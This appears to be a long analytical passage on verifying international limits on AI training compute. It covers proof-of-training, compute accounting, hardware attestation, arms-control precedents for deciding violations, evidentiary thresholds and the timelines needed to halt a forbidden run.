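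Forgery is a harder problem here than in the ownership disputes for which Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning, because a violator, unlike someone who steals a model, knows the true training history and may be willing to spend as much compute on the forgery as on the forbidden run. Shavit calls a protocol J-efficient if the check takes at most J time, and F-hard if no method that runs in less than F time can produce a forgery that is likely to pass. The goal is a small J and a large F. In 2023, Shavit had no protocol with a proven F, and researchers had already found ways to deceive the original proof-of-learning method.

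The prover must commit to a transcript before learning which tests it will face, and the verifier can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. The prover could also commit to its settings and data before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will record. Neither this nor a random data order is possible for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its training data as it goes, so an important stage of modern training lacks both defences.

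### Small differences between honest runs

Even an honest transcript is not exactly repeatable. Chips round every result, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. In the 16-bit format FP16, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 gives 2,048 again. If the chip adds the two ones first, the total is 2,050. Thousands of chips working in parallel don't always add in the same order, and the small differences accumulate from one update to the next.

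The tolerance ε allows for this noise. If it is too small, honest provers fail the test, and if it is too large, a forger has room to adjust the weights. Shorter segments leave less time for differences to build up but require the prover to store more checkpoints.

Recent work has made more progress on checking how models are run than on checking how they are trained. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, developers can apparently control hardware randomness with little overhead when they run a finished model. A verifier could then repeat a random sample of a chatbot's answers and require a very close match. This is useful because a large share of AI computing goes to serving users, and that also needs checking. For training, the paper cites experiments by Choi and colleagues in which random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. The experiments were limited,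 and using a different type of chip adds further variation. Ansari's (2026) review of 20 proposed mechanisms, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still classes proof of training as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

### Accounting for every chip-day

A perfect transcript shows that a declared job was real, but not that the list of declared jobs is complete. The verifier can test for completeness through compute accounting, which compares the total time the chips were busy with the time the declared jobs should have taken.

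Take the prover with 100,000 chips again, each capable of 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day at full speed, and apply the lower limit of 10^25 FLOP. Electricity meters show that all the chips were busy for 30 days, which makes 3,000,000 chip-days. The prover declares jobs that add up to 9.33 × 10^25 operations, none of them a training run above the limit, and sample re-runs confirm them. If the chips work at 40 per cent of full speed, the calculation is:

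operations per chip-day: 8.64 × 10^19 × 0.4 ≈ 3.46 × 10^19

chip-days accounted for: 9.33 × 10^25 / (3.46 × 10^19) ≈ 2,700,000

chip-days unexplained: 3,000,000 − 2,700,000 = 300,000

operations possible in that time: 300,000 × 3.46 × 10^19 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25

The missing time is just enough for one forbidden run.

This result depends heavily on the figure of 40 per cent. If the prover's engineers reach 45 per cent, the declared jobs took only 2,400,000 chip-days, and the unexplained time doubles to 600,000. The verifier can protect itself by assuming the highest speed that anyone could achieve, but this puts honest provers under suspicion. A verifier who assumes 45 per cent would think that a prover who works at 40 and declares everything was hiding about 333,000 chip-days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the verifier could help such provers become more efficient.

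If the verifier tolerates a gap of that size instead, a prover who really works at 45 per cent can use a ninth of its chips in secret. Those chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days and 10^26 FLOP in under eight months. Accounting is therefore much better at ruling out a large, fast run than a small or slow one.

The true speed is hard to establish from outside. Depending on the job and the software, a chip may do useful work at anything from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of its full speed. The verifier could estimate the number of operations from the power the chips draw, but the relationship between power and operations varies with the type of arithmetic, the movement of data and the weather. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the speed changed by 1 to 2 per cent over the course of a day. The verifier could also compare power use over time with the pattern that the declared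 job should produce. A prover might be able to imitate that pattern with fewer chips, and researchers do not yet know how difficult this would be.

Provers can also overstate how much compute their declared jobs used, by reporting one job twice or submitting code full of calculations that never ran. Duplicates are fairly easy to find, but padded code is harder to recognise. Good accounting, however, makes transcripts more reliable, because a prover whose chip time is almost fully explained has little compute left to prepare a forgery.

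### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines these checks with others into six layers, each of which could in principle support all four claims by itself. The first layer uses security features inside the AI chips. The chips sign a record of the code and data they process, which confirms that the declared jobs are accurate. They also keep a protected count of those records, so the prover can't simply delete one. The count tracks chip time far more precisely than an electricity meter does. To deal with hidden sites, the layer would rely on chips that won't run unapproved work.

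The next two layers use separate devices. In one, network taps sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared jobs. Traffic that no declared job explains may indicate hidden work. In the other, re-running samples shows whether the declarations are accurate, while power meters and other sensors separately provide the total for the accounts.

The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They can point to hidden sites and expose false declarations or secret jobs. They also strengthen the technical layers, because a prover would need people to tamper with chips or prepare forgeries, and those people may talk. The Llama 3 paper names 529 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper names 1,254. But a state could restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched group, and the more of the work AI does, the smaller that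 group can be.

The layers are not fully independent. Both off-chip layers send sensitive data to chips that the two sides have jointly secured, so a flaw in that equipment could undermine both layers at once. Even so, a prover would find it harder to get a false claim past several layers than past one.

### Four ways to check without seeing everything

All the technical layers need some way to test confidential data. The main candidates differ in how much they reveal, what they cost and whom the parties have to trust.

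| Method | What the verifier learns | Main cost | What the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | A signed result and which program produced it | Secure chips throughout the data centre, which may mean replacing existing ones | The chip's designer and manufacturer, and its protection against tampering |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Only that a stated result is correct | Far too much extra computation for a large training run | The mathematics, and that the inputs came from the real job |
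| Network monitoring | Whether sampled traffic fits the declared jobs | Devices on every server, or redesigned links between chips | The devices, and the absence of connections that bypass them |
| Jointly verified data centre | Whether the prover passed an agreed test | A secured site with suitable chips, and repeated computation | The machines inside, and the controls on what leaves the site |

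Confidential computing is a feature of some processors that lets several parties encrypt their data so that only one agreed program on one particular machine can read it. The chip then issues an attestation, a signed statement of which code it ran. The UK AI Security Institute has used this technology in a pilot with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. But such protections have a mixed record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and by Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Hardware flaws are usually permanent, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari argues that verifiers should aim for chips that reliably show signs of tampering, since chips that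 no state can break into are probably not achievable.

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that lets others check that a computation gave a certain result without seeing the inputs. It would protect the prover's secrets best, but in 2023 Shavit judged the technique too inefficient for long sequences of updates to models with billions of weights, and Ansari repeats that assessment in 2026. It can help with narrower questions, such as how far apart two checkpoints are, which helps the verifier decide where in the transcript to look more closely. Even a fast zero-knowledge proof of training would cover only the job the prover chose to present, so the verifier would still have to account for the rest of the chip time.

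Network monitoring can be used on chips that have no trustworthy security features of their own, but it can record only samples of the traffic. Servers exchange around 100 gigabytes a second, and chips within a server can exchange terabytes, so a device that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. The fastest links are also proprietary, and tapping them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. Nobody has yet worked out how to show from samples of the traffic that a cluster ran the declared code and nothing else.

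The jointly verified data centre is a permanent version of Shavit's trusted cluster. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, combines it with simple monitoring hardware inside the prover's own data centres. The two sides can secure such a site by dividing control over it. The verifier supplies and operates the machines, while the prover guards the building and limits what can leave it, if necessary with metal shielding against radio signals. But the most exact re-runs need the same type of chip as the original job, and if that chip comes from the prover's country, the verifier may worry about a hidden back door.

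Re-running transcripts seems the most practical of the four methods, because it doesn't depend on the prover's chips remaining secure or on a breakthrough in cryptography. But the site can test only the files that the prover brings to it, so the scheme needs monitoring hardware elsewhere. Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort.

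### Transparency against security

A state that proves its compliance has to reveal something about its most valuable technology. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political obstacle to some agreements. A transcript is an extreme case, since it contains the data, the method and the finished model. Whoever steals it can run the model immediately, and the owner can't undo the theft. Lists of data centres are less sensitive, although an enemy could use them to choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

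Some security measures also hinder verification. Encrypting the traffic between chips protects a model against theft, but it makes a network tap useless unless the prover shares the keys. A tap or sensor with hidden functions could also be used to spy on the data centre or sabotage it. To reduce this risk, the two sides could agree on one simple, open design, oversee its manufacture and take apart randomly chosen devices to check them.

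The verifier also wants to keep its test questions secret so that the prover can't prepare a model for them, while the prover wants to know what the verifier's program will extract. Restricting the program's output to pass or fail largely resolves this conflict, because a one-word result is too small to leak a model. But it leaves the verifier with very little evidence to show outsiders.

Citing the history of arms control, Shavit warns that the most demanding verification measures may make states less willing to comply. New methods can ease this conflict between strictness and compliance. Harack and colleagues note that better ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War widened the range of possible agreements and eventually helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. They expect similar progress for data centres, even those that militaries and intelligence agencies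 use for secret work. For AI-enabled weapons, they rate verification as very limited today and expect it to remain limited after five years of effort.

### Comparing a developer's own figures

Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' own compute figures, without an independent technical check. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, so a developer whose model is near that threshold has a reason to underreport.

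Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe a check that a regulator could apply with documents alone. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published their work as an external study, which does not represent the Commission's position. The developer reports its training compute in two ways, and the regulator compares them. The first estimate is the familiar product of chips, speed and training time, multiplied by the share of full speed that the chips achieved. The second uses the model and its data:

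training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model processes. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to change the weights takes about four more, for a total of about six. In models that use only some of their parameters at a time, this count includes only the active ones.

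Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and this formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Meta used 16,384 H100s, which at 40 per cent of full speed would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If the reported training time is close to that, the estimate from the hardware agrees with the one from the formula.

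Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, partly because developers don't always know exactly how efficiently their chips worked. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. For smaller gaps, the regulator could ask the developer to justify the figures in more detail. The wide margin protects honest developers but also weakens the test near the threshold. A developer who used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could report a hardware estimate of 0.8 × 10^25, and the difference would look like ordinary uncertainty.

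A developer that falsifies its figures consistently can avoid any discrepancy. If the developer of a model like Llama 3.1 divided both the number of tokens and the training time by five, it would report 3.1 trillion tokens and 13 days, and both estimates would come to about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. The estimates would still agree because the developer supplies the inputs to both. Comparing them can expose a careless lie or an honest mistake, but it can't show that the figures are true. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a direct check would require access to the hardware.

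A regulator without such access needs at least one figure that the developer does not control. The cloud provider's records are the best candidate, because a bill for 67 days on 16,384 chips would contradict a report of 13 days. But the usual gaps in cloud monitoring remain, and about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, where the EU would need other governments to cooperate. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers could volunteer their providers' records as proof of compliance. Developers with something to hide would have no reason to do so, though honest ones might well.

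The regulator could also estimate compute from the model's benchmark scores, since models trained with more compute generally score higher. This requires no confidential information and might expose a model that is far too capable for its reported compute. But better algorithms, which McCandlish credited with much of Anthropic's recent progress, can raise scores without more compute. High scores can therefore justify a closer look but don't prove that the developer filed a false report.

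## Who decides that a rule was broken

Suppose the accounts for 100,000 chips leave 300,000 chip-days unexplained, or rerunning the training produces the wrong weights. The verifier's engineers may be sure they have caught a forbidden run, but the prover will blame inefficient code or a software fault. Someone has to decide which explanation to accept.

Arms control specialists treat deciding whether a rule was broken as a separate job from collecting the evidence. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011), a report for the US Congress, describes how satellites and inspections supply data, analysts sort and compare them, and political leaders judge whether the other side has kept the treaty. If they think it hasn't, they choose a response. Woolf calls the judgment essentially political, because the data almost always leave some doubt and the treaty's wording may not settle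 what it allows. According to Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution*, inspectors under the American-Soviet treaties could therefore report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". This made their visits less confrontational and reflected how little an inspector can learn from one place on one day.

Nobody can judge compliance with a rule that the parties have not defined. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited the United States and Russia to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each, but they never agreed which warheads counted. Woolf points out that neither side could break the limit before 31 December 2012, because it applied only on that day. Compute thresholds have the same counting problem as long as there is no agreed standard for which compute counts.

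The definition also determines how early a violation can occur. The nuclear test-ban treaty prohibits explosions but not preparations for them, and Ifft notes that even clear evidence of preparations is not grounds for requesting an inspection. A compute rule that bans only runs past the limit has the same problem. A duty to declare every run above, say, a tenth of the limit would solve it, because an undeclared run would break the rule while there was still time to act.

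### Four ways to reach a finding

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) supplies data and leaves the judgment to states. A dispute in 2026 showed the limits of this arrangement. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Xiaodon Liang, 2026) reports that an American official accused China in February of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. China called the charge groundless. The CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its stations had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. But the network can identify only nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller, so the data could not establish their cause. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

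The American official also alleged that China had muffled the explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity. In hard rock this can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 400-tonne explosion could look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. The United States has since worked to improve its detection of small tests, and in September 2026 it set off chemical explosives underground for that purpose, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). Better instruments may reduce doubt about such events, but they don't give anyone the authority to settle a dispute.

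The treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, and nine of the 44 states that must ratify it first have not done so. The United States and China, the accuser and the accused, are both among the nine, so each is blocking the inspection that might settle their dispute. If the treaty entered into force, its 51-member Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide on a request for an inspection, and 30 members would have to approve it.

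China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) cited the CTBTO's first statement on the matter as a rebuttal of the American charge. Ifft warns against treating a lack of evidence as a rebuttal. An international body may know enough to say that a state broke a rule, but it can rarely certify that a state complied, because its inspectors may have missed the right site or arrived at the wrong time.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can go further. Its inspectors report to a 35-state Board of Governors, which can find by simple majority that a state has not complied with safeguards, the rules that let the agency check nuclear material. No member has a veto. The board's findings help small countries, since a state such as Bolivia, in Ifft's example, can hardly assess technical claims about Iran by itself. But the governors still represent governments and may vote with their allies. The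 board can also refer a case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a binding response. When the board referred North Korea in 2003, it reported both non-compliance and the agency's inability to verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. Reporting that inability is useful because inspectors can do so without guessing what they were prevented from seeing.

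The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) began naming perpetrators only after a political fight. Its fact-finding mission in Syria could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. A joint team with the UN named those responsible until Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in 2017. The following year, the OPCW's member states created a new investigation team by a two-thirds vote, which Russia could not veto.

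In the team's fifth report, the OPCW (2026) found "reasonable grounds" to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a cylinder of chlorine on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. Investigators had reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples. They cannot compel evidence, and only the OPCW's governing bodies can make a final finding of non-compliance. Syria could not veto the report, but it did not cooperate with the team until its government fell in December 2024. The finding came more than nine years after the attack. A finding that late may still help a prosecution, but it would come too late to stop a forbidden training run, which can finish in a month.

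A domestic regulator or court has much stronger powers. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and impose a fine. The developer has no vote on the decision, though it can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine. Officials can also block a finding by declining to open a case, which is a real risk when the developer is a national champion. A rival state would have good reason to doubt such a regulator's decision to clear a developer.

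Harack and colleagues describe two ways to get other countries to accept domestic findings. An international body could certify that each country has written the agreed standards into its law and applies them, as in civil aviation. Countries could also send experts to assess one another's regulators, as under the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Provers are likely to prefer these indirect checks because they keep foreigners away from their secrets, but direct checks give verifiers more reliable information.

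Rivals that agree on a rule for training compute could probably combine the best parts of these models. A technical team like the OPCW's would state what it believes happened and how sure it is, and a board like the IAEA's would vote on whether that amounts to a violation, with the accuser and the accused both abstaining. The team would be hard to staff. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that rivals may not agree on any third party as an auditor, which is one reason it is interested in hardware that can attest to facts without a third party.

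### Evidence that a state cannot show

An intelligence agency may learn about a forbidden run from an intercepted call or from an engineer on the project. If its government publishes the evidence, the prover can change its communications or arrest the engineer. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this a disclosure dilemma. In 1978 the United States had clear evidence that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. Publishing the evidence would have helped other countries to act, but the United States kept it secret. It had published its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and the director of the CIA concluded afterwards that the disclosures had damaged the agency's ability to collect intelligence.

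Removing the sensitive details before publication often makes the evidence useless. A court can't convict on a bare conclusion, and other governments know the accuser has an interest in the result. Showing the full evidence only to close allies protects the source better, but the accuser may need votes from governments it doesn't trust with its secrets.

The United States faced this problem in its dispute with Russia over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 it publicly accused Russia of testing such a missile but withheld most of the details, and it did not name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. Russia replied that the missile could fly no more than 480 kilometres. In 2019 it displayed one of the launch canisters, but observers could not tell from the canister how far the missile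 flew.

American officials eventually explained that Russia had tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some types of missile, and over short distances from a mobile one. Neither test looked like a violation by itself. Inspections under the treaty had stopped in 2001, so no neutral team could check either side's account. NATO's members jointly endorsed the charge in December 2018, more than four years after the United States first made it. Russia never accepted it, and the treaty ended the next year. Podvig and Woolf (2019) conclude in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, from this and earlier disputes, that success in resolving them often depends more on politics than on technical questions.

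The American case against Iraq looked stronger to many people at the time, but it was false. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell played intercepted conversations to the Security Council, showed satellite images and described informants' reports. The United States invaded the following month and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. An Iraqi defector whose account of mobile weapons laboratories was central to the case later admitted making it up. Powell's audience had seen unusually detailed intelligence but could not question the defector.

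UN inspectors were working in Iraq at the same time and had visited hundreds of sites. The United States had promised them incriminating information but, according to Ifft, did not provide it, either because it held some back or because the information did not exist. The inspectors' failure to find weapons was therefore better evidence than many governments recognised. The two cases suggest that neither secrecy nor openness is a good guide to whether a charge is true, and that it matters most that someone outside the accusing government can test the charge.

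To do this without exposing the source, Ifft suggests that an intelligence agency can tell inspectors where to look but not how it knows. Inspectors will learn over time whose tips are reliable. For a hidden data centre, the tip could be an address. For a secret job in a known data centre, it could be a list of chips to sample and the days on which they did the work. If the inspectors find the evidence themselves, they can show it to others, and the original source no longer matters. The test-ban treaty allows states to use their own intelligence to request an inspection. Some governments opposed this during the negotiations because they expected states with better technology to use it unfairly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*.

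When a tip is not enough, Carnegie and Carson want a state to give its evidence to a few vetted officials at an international organisation, who would check it in confidence and publish only their conclusion. The officials' conclusion is more credible than the state's own because they have less at stake. Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested the idea on nuclear proliferation in *The Disclosure Dilemma*. They found that better protection of intelligence at the IAEA led states to share more of it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The increase in sharing is more direct evidence for the idea, since governments give up nuclear projects for many reasons.

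Such a vault has drawbacks. States choose which secrets to hand over, so those with the best intelligence can influence which violators the organisation pursues. The protection is also imperfect. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems.

An AI inspectorate would also have to guard the prover's secrets, which might include a complete model. Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors could examine the files at a sealed site and report only a yes or no for each question. Assessors' memories can't be wiped afterwards as a computer's can, so they might have to accept a ban on working for any government or major AI company for several years. In extreme cases they might have to live in isolation, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

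### How much proof each response needs

A verifier who is 30 per cent sure of a violation should probably inspect the site but should not impose crippling sanctions. The required certainty depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let p be the probability that the prover broke the rule, F the harm that a response does if the prover is innocent (a false positive), and M the harm from holding back that response if the prover is guilty (a false negative). Responding is better when the expected harm of holding back is greater:

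p × M > (1 − p) × F

p > F / (F + M)

The costs below are invented, but they show how far the standard can vary between responses to the same evidence.

| Response | Harm if the prover is innocent (F) | Harm from holding back if guilty (M) | Respond if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 1 | 30 | 3% |
| Temporary halt | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Public finding | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Severe penalty | 190 | 10 | 95% |

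A reasonable suspicion is enough to justify an inspection, because a needless inspection takes some time and exposes a few secrets, while failing to carry out a needed one may let a forbidden run continue. Even the weak satellite test from the search for hidden data centres, whose alarms were correct only 4.5 per cent of the time, would barely meet the standard in the table. If inspections did twice as much harm to innocent provers, the standard would rise to about 6 per cent and the test would no longer meet it. Protecting secrets during inspections reduces this harm, so it also allows the verifier to follow up weaker leads.

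A temporary halt needs stronger evidence, but it can begin well before there is proof. At $30,000 each, the 38,600 chips in the worked example cost about $1.16 billion. If they last five years, leaving them idle for a week wastes about $4.5 million of their value. The delay could cost an innocent developer much more if a competitor releases its model first, so the verifier should set an end date for the halt and might have to compensate the developer for a mistake. Missing a real violation is worse, because nobody can reliably recall a finished model once its owner has copied it.

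The decision on a halt also has to be quick. If a council took the 96 hours that the test-ban treaty allows, a prover using all 100,000 chips at full speed could complete a third of a 10^26 FLOP run in that time, and a 10^25 FLOP run on 38,600 chips would be over. A single official would need the authority to order the halt, and the board would review the order afterwards, much as a judge can issue a short emergency order before hearing both sides in full.

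A public finding is usually less urgent, and there is more reason to wait for better evidence. The finding should at least be more likely true than false, and it should rest on several kinds of evidence that are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. The OPCW uses "reasonable grounds", a standard that is common among international fact-finders and lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, but its team supported the Kafr Zeita finding with chemical analysis, witnesses and satellite images. A false accusation harms the prover and makes the next accusation harder to believe. If the verifier stays silent about a real violation, other developers may conclude that the rule no longer matters.

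But publicity can weaken a rule even when the accusation is true. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicizing violations shows everyone how common they are and how threatening they may be, which can tempt others to break the rule too. For a late report or a miscounted test run, a private correction may work better. Ifft judges that the confidential commissions in which Washington and Moscow discussed similar problems were generally effective. Private handling is riskier when a developer has trained a model far past the limit, because other states may need to know to protect themselves.

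Severe penalties require near certainty that a violation occurred and who committed it. Lifting a sanction doesn't bring back a company it bankrupted, and the war in Iraq showed how much harm a mistaken charge can do when the response is force. Under this standard, some guilty provers will escape the heaviest penalties, but the verifier can still respond to weaker evidence by inspecting them more often or ordering a halt.

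The planned response to violations also determines what monitoring has to achieve. In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty adequately verifiable if they could detect militarily significant violations in time to offset them. The Reagan administration also wanted to catch smaller violations, because letting them pass was politically damaging, and called its stricter standard "effective verification". Woolf notes that the two standards looked similar in practice. An AI regime meant to stop dangerous models would need early warning of large training runs, while one meant to punish every breach of a compute limit would need precise records of small runs.

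### When the prover refuses an inspection

A prover that has followed the rules can usually show it by letting inspectors in, so a refusal looks suspicious. For example, Syria's former government refused to cooperate with the OPCW's investigators for years, and after it fell the organisation found dozens of undeclared chemical weapons in the country, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). If refusing had no consequences, violators would refuse, and inspections would catch only the careless ones.

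But innocent provers can have good reasons to refuse. In a trade dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea withheld its firms' costs because, it said, competitors could use them. Carnegie and Carson report that outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting business secrets or hiding a violation. A developer guarding its weights, or a state guarding a military data centre, could leave outsiders with the same doubt. Iraq obstructed UN inspectors through much of the 1990s. Many governments took this as a sign of hidden weapons, but the stockpiles they expected to find in 2003 were not there.

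How much a refusal reveals depends on how often innocent provers refuse. Suppose that an alarm gives a 4.5 per cent chance of a violation and that 90 per cent of guilty provers would turn inspectors away. If 30 per cent of innocent provers would do the same, the refusal raises the chance of guilt to only 12 per cent:

(0.045 × 0.9) / (0.045 × 0.9 + 0.955 × 0.3) ≈ 12%

If just 2 per cent of innocent provers would refuse, the chance rises to 68 per cent. Under the table's standards, a refusal would justify a temporary halt in the second case but not in the first.

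The verifier can make refusals more informative by offering inspections that innocent provers have little reason to fear. It could let the prover choose among hosting a visit, sending sampled chips to a neutral site, and undergoing a check whose only output is pass or fail. A prover that rejects all three can much less plausibly claim to be protecting its secrets.

The agreement can also make refusing an inspection itself a violation, with a fixed consequence such as a halt at the site until inspectors have entered. The board would then only have to establish that the prover turned the inspectors away, which is far easier to prove than what its chips were computing. The board would still need separate evidence to find that the prover had trained a forbidden model or to impose the penalty for doing so.

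## Stopping a training run before it is complete

A refused inspection can justify a halt, but a halt achieves little once the model is finished and its owner can copy it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that even an owner who deletes every copy may have no way to prove it to other states. Prevention therefore has a deadline:

time to detect + time to prove + time to decide + time to shut down < time until the model is dangerous or complete

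Both sides count from the first day of training. Because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, the deadline is in practice the day the run reaches the compute limit.

### How long the verifier has

Harack and colleagues distinguish four moments in a verification scheme. The prover follows or breaks the rule, then gives the verifier a commitment, such as a set of hashes, to what its chips did. The verifier later checks the prover's account, and enforcement follows if the check fails. Technical limits cause some of the gaps between these moments, but a prover may also ask for delay, because holding its data in escrow lowers the risk of exposing secrets. A regime that only punishes violators can accept these delays, but stopping a run requires enforcement before the run finishes. In the worked example, the forbidden run takes 30 days, so all the gaps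 together must fit within that time.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies a similar condition to two rival states that have paused frontier AI development. In its model, one state is six months ahead. If the other secretly resumes work, the leader must detect this and restart its own programme before its rival catches up. It has 12 months to do so if the work resumes at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumes after one year and 5.7 months if it resumes after two. The window shrinks because the model assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months while AI development stands still. A rule that allowed a year for the response would therefore be safe only at the start of the pause.

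Gan's figures come from an illustrative scenario, but growing computing power also leaves less time to stop a single run. If the prover in the worked example doubled its stock to 200,000 chips, it could reach 10^26 FLOP in under six days.

### Notice before training starts

The verifier has more time if it learns of a run before training starts. A developer that follows the rules can give early notice because it plans a large run months ahead. Erben and colleagues describe six points at which the developer could notify a regulator.

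| Point in development | When | What the developer knows | Weakness as a time for notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Rough size of the model and the most compute available | Very uncertain |
| Architecture design | 1 to 3 months before | Design, approximate number of parameters, amount of data | Compute estimate still uncertain |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | A tested design and its settings | Plans may still change |
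| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and reserved chips | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | Actual use of the chips | Developer has already committed large resources |
| Completion | Typically 2 to 6 months after the start | Exact total | Too late to prevent anything |

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers give notice when they commit resources to a training run. At that point, the developer can state which chips it will use, how efficiently it expects them to work, and the shortest and longest time the run might take. A regulator could use this information to calculate when the run will pass the threshold. Developers that train a model continuously have no single moment of commitment, so Erben and colleagues suggest that these developers give notice once they adopt a plan that will exceed the threshold within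 a set period.

The EU AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission after they know that a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. This weakens the recommended timing. A developer that commits its chips three days before training could lawfully send the notice on day 11 of training, when the run in the worked example would be more than a third complete. To prevent a run, a rule would have to require notice before training starts and make the developer wait for an answer.

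### An alarm at a quarter of the limit

A developer that breaks the rule in secret won't give notice, so the verifier has to find the run while it is still small. Requiring developers to declare runs that are still well below the limit makes this possible. Suppose this duty starts at an alarm level of a quarter of the limit, or 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The prover's 38,600 chips pass that level on day 7.5, and the verifier wants a 90 per cent chance of discovering the run by day 15.

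Shavit's sampling formula gives the number of inspections, with the alarm level in place of the limit and 7.5 days in place of 30. The run still uses 38.6 per cent of the prover's chips, but each chip has had less time to record a snapshot:

chance of a snapshot in 7.5 days: 1 − e^(−0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 0.528

chance that one inspected chip exposes the run: 0.386 × 0.528 ≈ 0.204

chips to inspect: log(0.1) / log(0.796) ≈ 10.1

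The verifier therefore has to inspect 11 chips in that week. Before rounding up, this comes to about 500 inspections a year, which is still only one chip in 200. The monthly scheme takes about 60 inspections a year, but it catches a run only after the run has passed the limit.

If the run is discovered on day 15, 15 days remain to stop it. The verifier might need seven days to re-run parts of the training and hear the prover's explanation. A council could take four days to decide, as the test-ban treaty allows, and inspectors might need one more day to reach the site and shut it down. That leaves three days to spare.

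But the verifier doesn't know when the run began, so inspectors may come at the wrong time. If they visit on days 11 and 18.5 of the run, the chance of discovery by day 15 is only about 74 per cent, because few chips hold an incriminating snapshot on day 11. Spreading the inspections evenly removes this dependence on timing, but the verifier must then inspect about 19 chips every 7.5 days to keep the chance at 90 per cent.

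A fast run is harder to stop. With all 100,000 chips at full speed, the prover finishes before day 12, so an inspection on day 15 comes too late. To discover the run at its halfway point, the verifier has to inspect eight chips every 2.9 days, or about 1,000 a year. This is affordable, but it leaves less than six days for proof, decision and shutdown, which took 12 days in the schedule above. Hiring more inspectors would not speed up a council's decision, so the verifier has to order the halt before completing the proof, or rely on measures that don't depend on discovering the run.

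### Approval, licences and shared keys

Five measures could block a forbidden run that nobody has noticed. The table shows how mature Ansari judged each one to be in April 2026, on a scale from ready for use to speculative, meaning that there is no clear way to build it.

| Measure | What goes in | What comes out | Who holds the power | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before a run | Training plan with a compute estimate | Permission or refusal | A regulator, or inspectors from several states | Licensing rules based on developers' reports are ready for use |
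| Expiring chip licence | A request from the chip | A limited allowance of computation | Whoever holds the signing key | Needs research and development |
| Keys held by several parties | A licence request or training plan | A valid licence if enough parties sign | The parties jointly | Speculative |
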